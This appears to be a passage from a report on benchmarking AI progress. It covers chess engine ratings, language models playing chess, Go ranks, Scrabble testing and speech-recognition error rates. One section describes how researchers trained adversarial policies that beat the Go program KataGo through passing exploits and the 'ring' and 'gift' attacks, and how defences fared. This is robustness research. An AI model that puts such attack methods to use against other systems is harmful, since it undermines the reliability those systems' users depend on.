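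Such errors can affect questions beyond chess. Grace wanted to know whether sharing code speeds up progress, and chess seemed a good case because the developer of Houdini, then the top program, credited open-source programs with much of its strength. Her data showed a jump in 2008 and no progress afterwards, so there was no recent improvement for open code to explain. But her data for those years came from rating lists whose top ratings were falling and whose methods were changing. The top rating on the SSDF list rose another 348 points by 2023. The flat period was therefore too short and too noisy to be evidence against open code, though the later gain does not prove that open code helped.

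#### Why one tester writes "Celo"

A chess program's Elo rating of 3600 may not be comparable to a grandmaster's rating. The SSDF originally tied its scale to human ratings through games between programs and Swedish players, but those games date from the early years of the list. Since then, the link has depended on a long chain of games between programs. Each step assumes that a 100-point lead over another program would be worth as much against people, and nobody can check this for programs that are far stronger than any person.

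Checking the programs' ratings against human ratings again would be hard. If the two scales did match, a human player rated 2800 would score about 1 per cent against a program rated 3586, or one point in 93 games, so even several hundred games would give only a crude estimate of the gap. Pohl concludes that there are no realistic human Elo numbers for such programs, and calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo. A modern rating measures how a program does against other programs, and the number of points by which it exceeds the world champion's comes largely from the chain of games between programs.

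#### Draws and chosen openings

The best programs draw so often that differences in strength barely show in their ratings. In the worked example, Stockfish won 6.6 games for every one it lost. Its lead would be about 327 points if only those decisive games counted, but the draws reduced it to 100. On CEGT's main list, Stockfish 18 was in fourth place with a rating of 3612, and the program in thirty-ninth place was only 46 points behind.

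Testers respond by choosing the openings. Pohl starts his games from positions that favour White, and the programs play each position twice, switching colours. In his list of January 2026, White won 49.7 per cent of 120,000 games and Black won 0.8 per cent. The other 49.5 per cent were draws, compared with 61.9 per cent in Schröder's Stockfish test. Pohl's method makes differences in strength easier to detect, but it also makes the size of the rating gap depend on how strongly the openings favour White.

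The rating gaps between programs also depend on how the tester counts results. Pohl recalculated his list from the same games, counting each pair of games as a single result, so that 1½–½ or 2–0 is one win. The newest Stockfish's lead over Stockfish 17.1 grew from 22 points to 68, and the distance from the top of the list to the bottom grew from 209 to 519. The order of the programs hardly changed. Pohl argues that counting pairs gives more reliable results, because the gaps at least doubled while the margin of error grew by a factor of only 1.375.

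This is why the slower climb after 2008 is hard to interpret. Programs may have improved less, or their improvements may have turned some losses into draws and made wins only slightly more frequent, which adds few points. Ratings from balanced games between near-perfect players would eventually level off whatever the programmers did, even though Elo ratings have no formal maximum.

#### Which computer for which program

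Which program is best can also depend on the hardware. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors, while Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0) relies on a neural network that runs best on graphics cards. Schröder (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, includes Leela partly because other lists neglect it, and he agreed with another forum user that no configuration is clearly fair to both programs. Leela was ahead of Stockfish on his list in January 2026, but Stockfish had won the last six finals between the two at TCEC, a long-running competition for chess programs. Schröder notes that Stockfish could use 512 processor threads there against Leela's eight graphics cards.

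### Language models at the chessboard

General language models were at first much weaker than these programs. In early results from *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, each model played 30 games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. The models could ask to see the board and a list of legal moves, but they won no games. Most of their draws came from reaching the 200-move limit. Stockfish beat the random player every time, in an average of 32 moves.

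Models that reason at length before answering did better. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested over 50 models in the same kind of set-up, and OpenAI's o3, at a low reasoning setting, reached 758 Elo against chess engines. According to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the testers place each model on the Chess.com rating scale using its games against the random player and Komodo Dragon, a chess engine whose weaker settings have Chess.com ratings. They warn that the results aren't comparable with ratings from other groups of players. They give no rating to a model that won or lost every game, because the Elo formula has no finite answer for a score of 0 or 100 per cent.

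Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with an exhibition chess tournament between eight models. Jacobs's *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete* reports that the models could not use a chess engine and were given no list of legal moves. Each model had up to 60 minutes per move and could forfeit a game by repeatedly choosing illegal moves. o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final, where Grok blundered away its queen more than once, according to the Daily Times' *OpenAI outsmarts Grok 4 to win AI chess tournament* (2025).

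A knockout event like this makes poor data because each pairing lasted only about four games. The leaderboard behind it is better. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred matches between every pair of models, though a later statement from the organisers, quoted by Chessdom, gives the number as 40 or more. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places, well above the previous Gemini generation. Kelly works for Google DeepMind, which makes those models and helped to launch the platform, so an outside check would strengthen the result.

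Another leaderboard, in *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026), points to a similar order. In April 2026 it listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first among 265 models, with a rating of 1869. This rating is not comparable with o3's 758 because the two come from different opponents and different scales, so the difference of about 1,100 points does not measure a gain over the few months between them. The results do support the conclusion that the best models went from failing to beat random moves to playing purposeful chess within about two years.

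Puzzle scores do not depend on opponents, since every model faces the same positions. Epoch AI released a second version of its chess puzzles in October 2026, reran every model it could, and stopped showing the old scores because they were not exactly comparable. Its human baseline is five players rated from 1700 to 2400, who solved between 40 and 75 per cent of about 20 puzzles. A player rated 2035 did as well as the one rated 2400 and better than one rated 2265. With so few puzzles, the baseline allows only a rough comparison between models and human players.

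Language models' ratings should form a separate series. Adding them to the record for chess programs would make playing strength appear to have dropped back to its level forty years earlier. A language model's rating depends partly on whether it can keep track of the board and follow the rules in text, and it may lose a game through an illegal move before its strategy matters.

Some systems combine a language model with a specialist chess program. Queen, which researchers at Princeton released in October 2026, is a language model that contains a network from the chess program Leela to read the position. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for Queen, 2987 for the Leela network alone and 514 for the language model without it. The last figure is doubtful as a measurement because the model lost all 32 of its games, so the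 rating must rest on some added assumption. But there is little doubt that most of Queen's strength comes from Leela, which already existed. If Queen's 2697 were included in a series of ratings for general language models, it would look like a leap in general ability.

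## Go and Scrabble: handicaps, weak spots and luck

Chess rating lists work because the programs on them are close enough in strength to take points from one another. For most of the history of computer Go, the best programs were so much weaker than good human players that an even game would have shown almost nothing. Go players already measured such large gaps by giving the weaker side a head start.

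### Stones and ranks

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In a handicap game, the weaker player puts an agreed number of stones on the board before the stronger player's first move. If the two then win equally often, the number of stones measures the difference in their skill.

Amateur ranks use the same unit, with one rank worth about one stone. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank is 1 dan, and from there the numbers go up. Professionals have their own dan ranks, with much smaller steps. Online servers such as KGS calculate each user's rank from results against other users, so a program that plays there gets a rank on the same scale as people.

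The value of a stone in Elo points depends on the level of the players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, give the European Go Federation's formula for the chance that player A beats player B in an even game:

*P* = 1 / (1 + ((3300 − *G*ₐ) / (3300 − *G*ᵦ))⁷)

*G* is a player's rating on the federation's scale, where 2 dan is 2200 and each rank is 100 points. The last column below converts the resulting chances into Elo points.

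| Players, one rank apart | Stronger player's chance of winning | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kyu and 11 kyu | 58% | 54 |
| 2 dan and 1 dan | 65% | 106 |
| 6 dan and 5 dan | 72% | 162 |

A program that gains one stone a year gains Elo points about three times as fast at 6 dan as at 10 kyu, so steady progress in stones looks like acceleration in Elo points.

### About a stone a year

Grace based her estimate of one stone a year for three decades on several sources of very different quality. The Ing Cup, a tournament for Go programs, ended each year with a challenge in which the winning program played young trainee professionals of about 6 dan. The organisers offered larger prizes for winning with smaller handicaps. The record handicap fell by a little under a stone a year, but unevenly. It dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another time it stayed the same for three years.

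Some of this unevenness came from the contest itself. Handicaps changed in steps of two stones, so the results could not show a one-stone improvement. A 17-stone handicap is also far above the usual maximum of nine. A program given that many stones mainly has to keep its lead, which is a different task from winning an even game.

The KGS data are better. Zen19, a version of a leading program of the time, improved by close to one dan a year between 2009 and 2013, playing mostly against human users. Sensei's Library, a Go wiki, lists when various programs reached a rank and held it for at least 20 rated games in a row, and shows about the same rate of improvement. Neither source controls for hardware, since the programs' owners could use any computer they liked.

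For the years before programs played on KGS, Grace also used estimates from Sensei's Library and from David Fotland, who wrote the program *The Many Faces of Go*. Fotland warned that the early data were poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The figure of a stone a year is therefore well supported for the last several years of the period, partly supported for the 1990s and weakly supported for the 1980s.

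Even KGS ranks compare programs with people imperfectly. According to Wang and colleagues, people concentrate less there than in a tournament, which makes the programs look stronger. But people can play the same program repeatedly until they find its weaknesses, while the program stays the same. Some may secretly use a Go program themselves, which would make the human ranks too high.

### AlphaGo's ratings and their link to people

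AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat a European professional in 2015 and the top-ranked player in the world in 2017. It combined deep neural networks with a search through possible sequences of moves.

| Version | Opponent | Result | Published rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, October 2015 | 5–0 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, May 2017 | 3–0 | 4,858 |
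| AlphaGo Zero | Other versions of AlphaGo, 2017 | No match against a person | 5,185 |

DeepMind calculated these ratings mainly from games between programs, and included the matches against Fan and Lee to tie the scale to human ratings, but so few games are weak evidence for that link. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee corresponds to a lead of 240 Elo points, but with only five games, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 160 points behind him to more than 900 ahead. Another program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, but Wang and colleagues calculate that even this result guarantees a win rate of only about 83 per cent.

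When a program is compared with people through other programs, its rating can depend on which ones are used. Wang and colleagues tried to place a copy of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, on the scale of goratings.org, a website that rates professionals. They started from older programs with known ranks on KGS. Using the program Pachi gave a rating of 3,813 or 3,419, depending on how much searching Pachi did, and using GnuGo gave 3,174. The highest of these is close to the 3,845 of the world's best player at the time, and the lowest would rank around 300th in the world. They also made an estimate using AlphaGo's match against Lee, which put the AlphaZero copy slightly above him.

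AlphaGo was clearly much stronger than earlier programs, but as Constantin pointed out, it also used far more hardware and data. We therefore can't conclude from its strength alone that it broke the earlier trend.

### The weak player that beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues made these estimates because they wanted to attack a program clearly stronger than any person. They chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It learns by playing against itself, and its strength depends on the number of *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. They estimated its rating at 512 visits to be about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human player.

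The researchers trained an adversary to play against KataGo, using only games against fixed copies of it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to see which moves it rated highest, but had no access to the network's internal values. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program that starts by playing at random would lose every game to a strong opponent, so the researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

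The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo without search by exploiting a quirk of the rules. In Go, a player who sees nothing left to gain may pass, and the game ends when both players pass. The adversary got KataGo to pass while the adversary still had hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. People would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, but under the computer rules in use, the territory containing them did not count for KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

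They trained another adversary against the corrected program, and it found a weakness in how KataGo plays. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then gradually surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. A person who had played Go for a few months might have seen how to save the stones.

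The ring attack won all 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo playing without search, and 97.3 per cent of another 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which KataGo takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost and gave it a billion visits to find a saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

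The adversary plays poorly against anybody else. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, where it ranked around 17 kyu.

The adversary scored 97.3 per cent against KataGo, which corresponds to an Elo rating about 620 points above KataGo's, but its results on KGS were close to a beginner's. No single rating can fit both results, because the Elo system puts all players in one order. Here the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and most amateurs beat the adversary. If a tester put them all in one pool, their ratings would depend heavily on how often each pair played.

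A human can also exploit the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the ring attack from the adversary's games and used it on KGS without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also beat it after giving it nine handicap stones. With nine stones, a professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. The attack also works on other leading programs, though the adversary, which had trained only on KataGo, won just 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

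A rating therefore describes how well a player does against the kinds of opponents in the pool. Large rings of stones were rare in the games behind KataGo's rating, so the rating did not reveal the problem. It is still good evidence that KataGo would beat a professional who plays normally, but it is much weaker evidence about how KataGo would do against an opponent who is looking for a weakness. A record that covers only ratings therefore does not show how reliable the programs are.

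#### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of its practice games started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, playing without search, beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games. But the adversary began winning again when the researchers trained it further against the new network.

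Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from Wu's training and two defences of their own. In the first, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in turn for nine rounds. In the second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type caused the weakness. They then trained a new attack against each program.

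| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final ring attack | 65,536 | 42% |
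| Vision transformer program | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot take a stone back because of a rule against repeating positions. More search helped KataGo against some attacks. According to *Beyond the Board*, the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65 per cent at 4,096 visits to 27 per cent at 65,536.

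These win rates should not be combined into a performance series, because the attackers changed along with the programs. The rise from 47 to 65 per cent between May and December 2023 doesn't show that KataGo got worse, since the later adversary had trained for longer. The computing power needed for a successful attack is probably a better measure of how well a program resists attack. The original ring adversary used about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's own training, and the gift adversary needed only 6 per cent. After the nine-round defence, an adversary that used less than 5 per cent won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The final adversary also won at high visit counts, but it used 26 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's training. That suggests the defence increased the computing power needed for a strong attack but didn't prevent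 one.

*ResTNet* (2024), from another team, reports some success with a network that combines the older design with a transformer. The ring adversary, which had been succeeding about 70 per cent of the time, did significantly worse against it. But Wu's training also stopped the original adversary, and a retrained one then succeeded. The published attacks seem to end with KataGo's May 2024 network, so they don't show whether later versions have the same weakness.

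### Scrabble: a few results and no series

Scrabble players draw their letters at random and can't see each other's, two difficulties that chess and Go don't have. Each player holds up to seven tiles from a bag of 100 and scores points by forming words on a shared board. Using all seven tiles in one turn earns 50 extra points.

Few results for Scrabble programs are on record. Brian Sheppard published a description of his program Maven in 2002. In *Variance Decomposition and Replication In Scrabble*, Thomas (2011) counts Maven among the first publicly tested programs to beat championship-level players. Quackle, a free program first released in 2006, beat the former world champion David Boys by three games to two that year. Both results show that programs could compete with the best human players, but there is no regular list for measuring progress since then.

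Quackle is still in use two decades later. *Bluffing in Scrabble* (2025) names it and Macondo as the analysis programs its authors know about. Researchers often use Quackle to study other things. *Statistical mechanics for Scrabble predicts strategy, entropy and language* (2026), for example, had it play roughly 100,000 games against itself to compare the patterns that words form on the board in different languages. Such work doesn't show whether today's programs are stronger than Maven, or by how much.

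#### What a series could measure

Win rate is the obvious metric, but it depends on the opponent. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Simulation-based Strategy Analysis* (2019) tested computer players of different skill levels. The strong ones beat the weak ones by a wide margin, but the differences shrank as both sides improved. Comparing win rates over time would require a fixed opponent, such as one version of Quackle with the same settings every time. The settings matter because Quackle comes with a quick "Speedy Player" and a slower "Championship Player". The Speedy Player doesn't look ahead. It plays the word with the highest total of points and estimated value of the tiles it would keep, with a small adjustment for the openings it would leave the opponent.

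Average points per game is easier to collect, but it is a weaker measure of strength. In Thomas's simulations, the Speedy Player going first averaged 435 points in Scrabble and 464 in Words With Friends, a similar game with a different board and different tile values. The program scored higher in the second game because more points were available, not because it played better. Two players who take risks and leave each other good openings can also both score highly.

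A third option is to measure the value lost per move. A strong program rates every legal play, and the tester records how far the chosen play falls short of the best one. This gives a result for every turn rather than every game, and it removes much of the luck in drawing tiles because the program rates each move given the tiles the player had. However, the program's ratings may be wrong. *Bluffing in Scrabble* presents a puzzle in which a player gains by misleading the opponent about the tiles in hand, and neither Quackle nor Macondo could fully check the solution. A good bluff might therefore be scored as a mistake. A new version of the program would also change everybody's scores, including those for old games.

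Changes to the dictionary affect all three metrics. Quackle needs a list of every permitted form of every word, and a new edition changes which plays are legal. Thomas found that the player who is likely to draw the Q loses about five points on average, because the letter makes it hard to use all seven tiles at once. If a new list added a few short words with Q, that loss would shrink and average scores would rise, even though nobody had become better. A program can also use the whole new list immediately, while people have to learn it, so a program's win rate against people could jump on the day the list changed. As with a corrected test set, the tester would have to rerun old programs to continue the series.

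#### How many games it takes

Suppose a new program wins 55 per cent of its games against an old one, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. A tester wants to know whether it is really better or just lucky. The usual standard is to accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference between two equal programs, and to want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If *p* is the new program's true win rate, and draws are rare enough to ignore, the number of games needed is approximately

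*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

For *p* = 0.55, this gives about 780 games.

| True win rate | Elo lead | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | about 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | about 780 |
| 60% | 70 | about 190 |
| 75% | 191 | about 30 |

A short match against a champion is therefore weak evidence of which player is stronger. Quackle's 3–2 win over Boys is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. A player who wins 55 per cent of games would win a best-of-five match only 59 per cent of the time.

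The formula applies to any game without draws, but luck makes small differences in skill especially hard to see in Scrabble. Thomas measured that luck by having two Speedy Players play 4.94 million games. He created 49,400 tile orders and used each for 100 games. One player drew from the front of the order and the other from the back, so each received much the same tiles in all 100 games with the same order. The order of the tiles accounted for half of the variation in the difference between the players' scores, and the way each game developed on the board accounted for the rest.

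That difference had a standard deviation of about 100 points. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, a 55 per cent win rate corresponds to an average lead of about 13 points a game. A blank tile, which can stand for any letter, is worth around 30 points to the player who draws it. One extra blank for the opponent could therefore more than cancel the better program's average lead.

Going first was worth about 14 points in Thomas's games. A program that always went first would win about 55 or 56 per cent of games against an exact copy of itself. The 2019 study of players with different skill levels found no such advantage, but it used different computer players, and an effect of this size is easy to miss without many hundreds of games. It is safer for the programs to take turns going first.

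A tester can learn more from each game by recording the winning margin as well as the winner. If the margins have the spread that Thomas found, about 500 games would be enough to detect the 13-point lead. Using each tile order twice, with the programs swapping places, would reduce the number to about 250, because the luck of the draw would largely cancel out. Pohl does something similar in chess by having his programs play each opening from both sides. But margins reward a program for running up the score, while a good player who is ahead may prefer a safe move that scores less.

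## Speech recognition: counting wrong words

To measure speech recognition, a tester plays a recording to a system and compares the output with a *reference transcript*, which people have made and checked by hand. Counting the differences is simple, but the score also depends on the kind of speech in the recording and on what the tester accepts as a match.

### Word error rate

A system can write a wrong word in place of the right one (a substitution), leave a word out (a deletion) or add a word that nobody said (an insertion). The *word error rate* combines all three:

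word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference transcript

Suppose a speaker says "please send the three boxes to my office on Monday", and the system writes "please send three foxes to my own office on Monday".

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | please | send | the | three | boxes | to | my | – | office | on | Monday |
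| System | please | send | – | three | foxes | to | my | own | office | on | Monday |
| Error | | | deletion | | substitution | | | insertion | | | |

Three errors against ten reference words give an error rate of 30 per cent. Both sentences have ten words, but comparing them position by position would give five errors, because the missing "the" shifts the next few words. NIST's software therefore looks for the alignment with the fewest errors, as Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo explain in *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation*.

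The error rate can exceed 100 per cent because a system can insert any number of words. If the speaker says only "yes" and the system writes "yes it is", two insertions against one reference word make 200 per cent. Because insertions count as errors, subtracting the error rate from 100 does not give the share of words the system got right. In the results NIST (2000) published for a test on telephone conversations, the best single system got 77.1 per cent of the words right, yet its error rate was 25.4 per cent. Substitutions contributed 15.2 points, deletions 7.7 and insertions 2.5. About 65 per cent of the utterances contained at least one error.

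Every error counts the same, however much it matters. In an example from KDnuggets' *The Evolution of Speech Recognition Metrics* (2022), a user says "wake me up at eight twenty five a m" and the system writes "wake me pat eight thirty five a m". Writing "pat" for "up at" counts as two errors, though a reader could guess what it meant, while the change from "twenty" to "thirty" counts as only one, even though it sets the alarm ten minutes late.

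The format of numbers also affects the score. In that example, three errors in nine words give an error rate of 33.3 per cent. If both transcripts give the time in figures and the tester counts the full stop, there are only seven items, and the same three errors give 42.9 per cent. Without a rule for writing numbers, a system that wrote "8:25" where the reference had "eight twenty five" would be marked as making three errors, even though it was correct.

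To avoid such accidents, NIST converts variant spellings to a single form and expands contractions before scoring. It also treats some words as optional, including hesitations such as "uh" in its telephone tests, so a system isn't penalized for leaving them out. Microsoft's researchers took advantage of this in 2016 by deleting every hesitation from their system's output before scoring it. Anyone compiling results should record the scoring rules with each one, since the same transcript can have different error rates under different rules.

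### A separate curve for each kind of speech

NIST's tests moved from people reading prepared sentences aloud to news broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings. For each kind of speech, the table shows the best error rates near the start and end of a period of work on it.

| Kind of speech | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to a naval database, read aloud | about 20% (late 1980s) | 3.6% (1991) |
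| Radio and television news | 27% (1995 pilot) | 13.5% (1998) |
| Telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection | about 67% (early 1990s) | 43% (mid-1990s) |
| Meetings, with several microphones on the table | 53.6% (2004) | 40.6% (2007) |

*Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports the figures for read speech and telephone calls, which include research results from outside NIST's own tests. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports the 13.5 per cent for news and a best rate of 16.2 per cent the year before.

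Speech recognition improved throughout this period, but the error rates in these results rise from 3.6 per cent in 1991 to 27 per cent in 1995 and 53.6 per cent in 2004 because each new kind of speech was harder than the read sentences that came first. NIST's chart gives each kind a separate line on a logarithmic scale.

Some evidence for this comes from using the same technology on different speech. *Learning string edit distance* reports that in the summer of 1996 the technology had an error rate above 45 per cent on Switchboard and below 5 per cent on read speech. Lippmann describes a more careful comparison by Mitch Weintraub, who recorded spontaneous conversations and then had the speakers read transcripts of them aloud. The machine's error rate was 52.6 per cent on the conversations and 28.8 per cent on the readings. The words were the same, so the way people speak in conversation accounted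 for nearly half of the errors on the conversations.

Error rates also depend on the help a system receives. On the naval questions, the 3.6 per cent rate relied on a list of which words could follow which. Without that list, the best rate was 17 per cent. At the 2007 meetings, the best system had an error rate of 25.7 per cent when each speaker wore a microphone, 40.6 per cent with several microphones on the table and 46.7 per cent with only one.

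Even on a single curve, changes from year to year can mislead. The best error rates for conference meetings recorded with several microphones on the table were 53.6, 38.1, 46.3 and 40.6 per cent from 2004 to 2007. The rise in 2006 is poor evidence that the systems got worse, because NIST changed the recordings between tests. The 2007 test used excerpts from only eight conference meetings, so one or two difficult ones could have noticeably changed the result.

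NIST had turned to meetings partly because systems had become too good at news, even though their error rate on news was still almost six times that of people. Fiscus and colleagues add a practical reason, which is that as machines approach human accuracy, mistakes and ambiguities in the reference transcript make up a larger share of the counted errors. If one reference word in fifty is wrong, a perfect transcript will have a measured error rate of about 2 per cent. Larger test sets and more careful references reduce the problem, but both are expensive.

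#### The longest curve

Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers, has the longest history. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives error rates of 43 per cent in 1995, 19.3 per cent in 2000, 15.2 per cent in 2004 and 8.0 per cent for IBM's new system. Part of this improvement came from more training data.

These figures come from different tests. The 19.3 per cent is Cambridge University's result, but NIST's published summary for 2000 lists Cambridge's best result as 25.4 per cent, probably because it also covers calls from CallHome, a harder collection of conversations between friends and relatives. The two parts are almost the same length, so the Cambridge system must have had an error rate of about 31 per cent on CallHome. Someone compiling results could copy either total from a reputable source and label it "NIST 2000".

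The last step in the series is also smaller than it looks. IBM's 15.2 per cent came from the 2004 evaluation, but its 8.0 per cent came from the Switchboard calls in the 2000 test. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) reported that one of the models they tested scored 8.0 per cent on the Switchboard calls and 11.0 per cent on the 2004 set. The like-for-like improvement since 2004 was therefore probably closer to four percentage points than seven.

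### The claims of human parity

By 2016 the best systems were close enough to people on Switchboard that the human baseline mattered a great deal. Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4 per cent, which Lippmann gives, but in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft (2016) could trace it only to a personal communication. They measured human performance on NIST's 2000 test set themselves.

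Microsoft already paid a company to transcribe recordings every week. One week, the researchers added the NIST calls to the batch without comment. As usual, one person transcribed each recording from scratch, and a second listened to it and corrected mistakes. The transcribers heard the same short clips as Microsoft's system, with only one side of the conversation. This separated the voices but removed the other speaker's words, which might have helped the transcribers guess an unclear phrase.

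Saon and colleagues at IBM doubted the result and ran their own experiment. They hired three transcribers, chosen by the supplier for the quality of their past work, and a senior transcriber who checked all three. The transcribers studied the official transcription guidelines and listened to the audio three or four times. The first pass took 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings, or about 44 to 52 hours for the 3.7 hours of speech. IBM used the transcriber with the lowest error rate as its human baseline.

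| Transcript | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's weakest transcriber, after checking | 5.6% | 7.8% |

Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity, but by IBM's measurements neither company's system had. IBM thought parity was within reach on Switchboard but called it "a distant dream" on CallHome, where its own system made about 50% more errors than the best human transcriber.

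*Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) compares the two methods and notes that IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment and that IBM chose the lowest error rate. But choosing the lowest rate explains only a little of the difference. IBM's three checked transcripts averaged 5.3 per cent on Switchboard and 7.4 per cent on CallHome, where Microsoft's rate was 11.3 per cent. Even before checking, IBM's weakest transcriber had a CallHome rate of 8.7 per cent.

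The main difference was in missed words. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. Xiong and colleagues suggest that professionals may prefer to omit a word they are unsure of, or may be under pressure to work quickly. Microsoft therefore measured routine commercial transcription, while IBM measured what a skilled person can do with more time and a checker.

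Microsoft's claim is reasonable as a comparison with routine work, but its lead was tiny. The Switchboard part of the test has about 21,400 words, so 0.1 of a percentage point is about 21 words. If each word were an independent trial, chance alone would give each error rate a margin of about 0.3 points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because errors cluster in particular speakers and calls. Small scoring decisions also matter when the lead is this small. Microsoft's system mistook a hesitation for an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" 29 times, while the company's transcribers did so only four times. The 3.5-point CallHome gap in IBM's experiment is much too large to be explained by chance or small scoring decisions.

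Switchboard was also an unusually easy test on which to match human accuracy. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the test also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations, and that their models were very good at memorising speech patterns. Almost all the training calls resembled Switchboard, with strangers talking fairly formally. CallHome did not match the training data in this way, which helps to explain why the machines' accuracy fell more than that of IBM's transcribers when they moved to it.

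Another concern is that repeated testing on the same calls can lead researchers to tune their systems to those calls. To allay this concern about the 2000 test, IBM's researchers also reported results on four other test sets. To show that machines had overtaken people at telephone speech, researchers would need to test them on new speakers and compare them with people transcribing under stated conditions, not just report a lower error rate on the Switchboard calls.

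### Speech outside the standard sets

Lippmann had already found that difficult conditions hurt machines more than people. When testers added car noise to sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, people's error rate stayed near 1 per cent. At the loudest noise level, the machine's error rate was 12.8 per cent, even with a sample of the noise to adapt to. Without adaptation, machine error rates exceeded 40 per cent at the two louder levels.

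Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues questioned the very low error rates that developers were reporting in *WER we are and WER we think we are* (2020). They tested three commercial systems on a public telephone test and on a private collection of real, spontaneous conversations. The error rates were significantly higher than the best published results. Commercial products may differ from the research systems that set records, so the type of speech may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results show that a customer could not have expected the published rates. Because the conversations are private, outsiders cannot easily repeat that part of the test.

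An average can also hide large differences between speakers. Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2020 that commercial systems made more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers in the United States. In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found that such errors harmed African American users psychologically, for example by making them feel like outsiders.

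An overall error rate can hide differences between groups of speakers. If nine-tenths of the words in a test come from speakers with an error rate of 5 per cent, and the rest from speakers with a rate of 20 per cent, the overall rate is 6.5 per cent, which matches neither group. Testers can avoid this problem by scoring the groups separately. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) did so in *Decoding disparities* for Black and white patients talking to nurses in home healthcare.

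The error rates in the 2020 studies are too old to describe current products, but the studies' criticism of the tests has held up better. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues at Google also concluded, in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (2021), that systems with impressive test results struggled to perform as well in other uses.

### The record in 2026

After its last meeting test, NIST returned to speech recognition with the *Open Speech Analytic Technologies Evaluations*, which began with a pilot in 2017 and had a first formal round in 2019, with recordings made in some of the most difficult acoustic conditions. The results belong on a new curve because the speech differs from the meetings, telephone calls and news used in the earlier tests.

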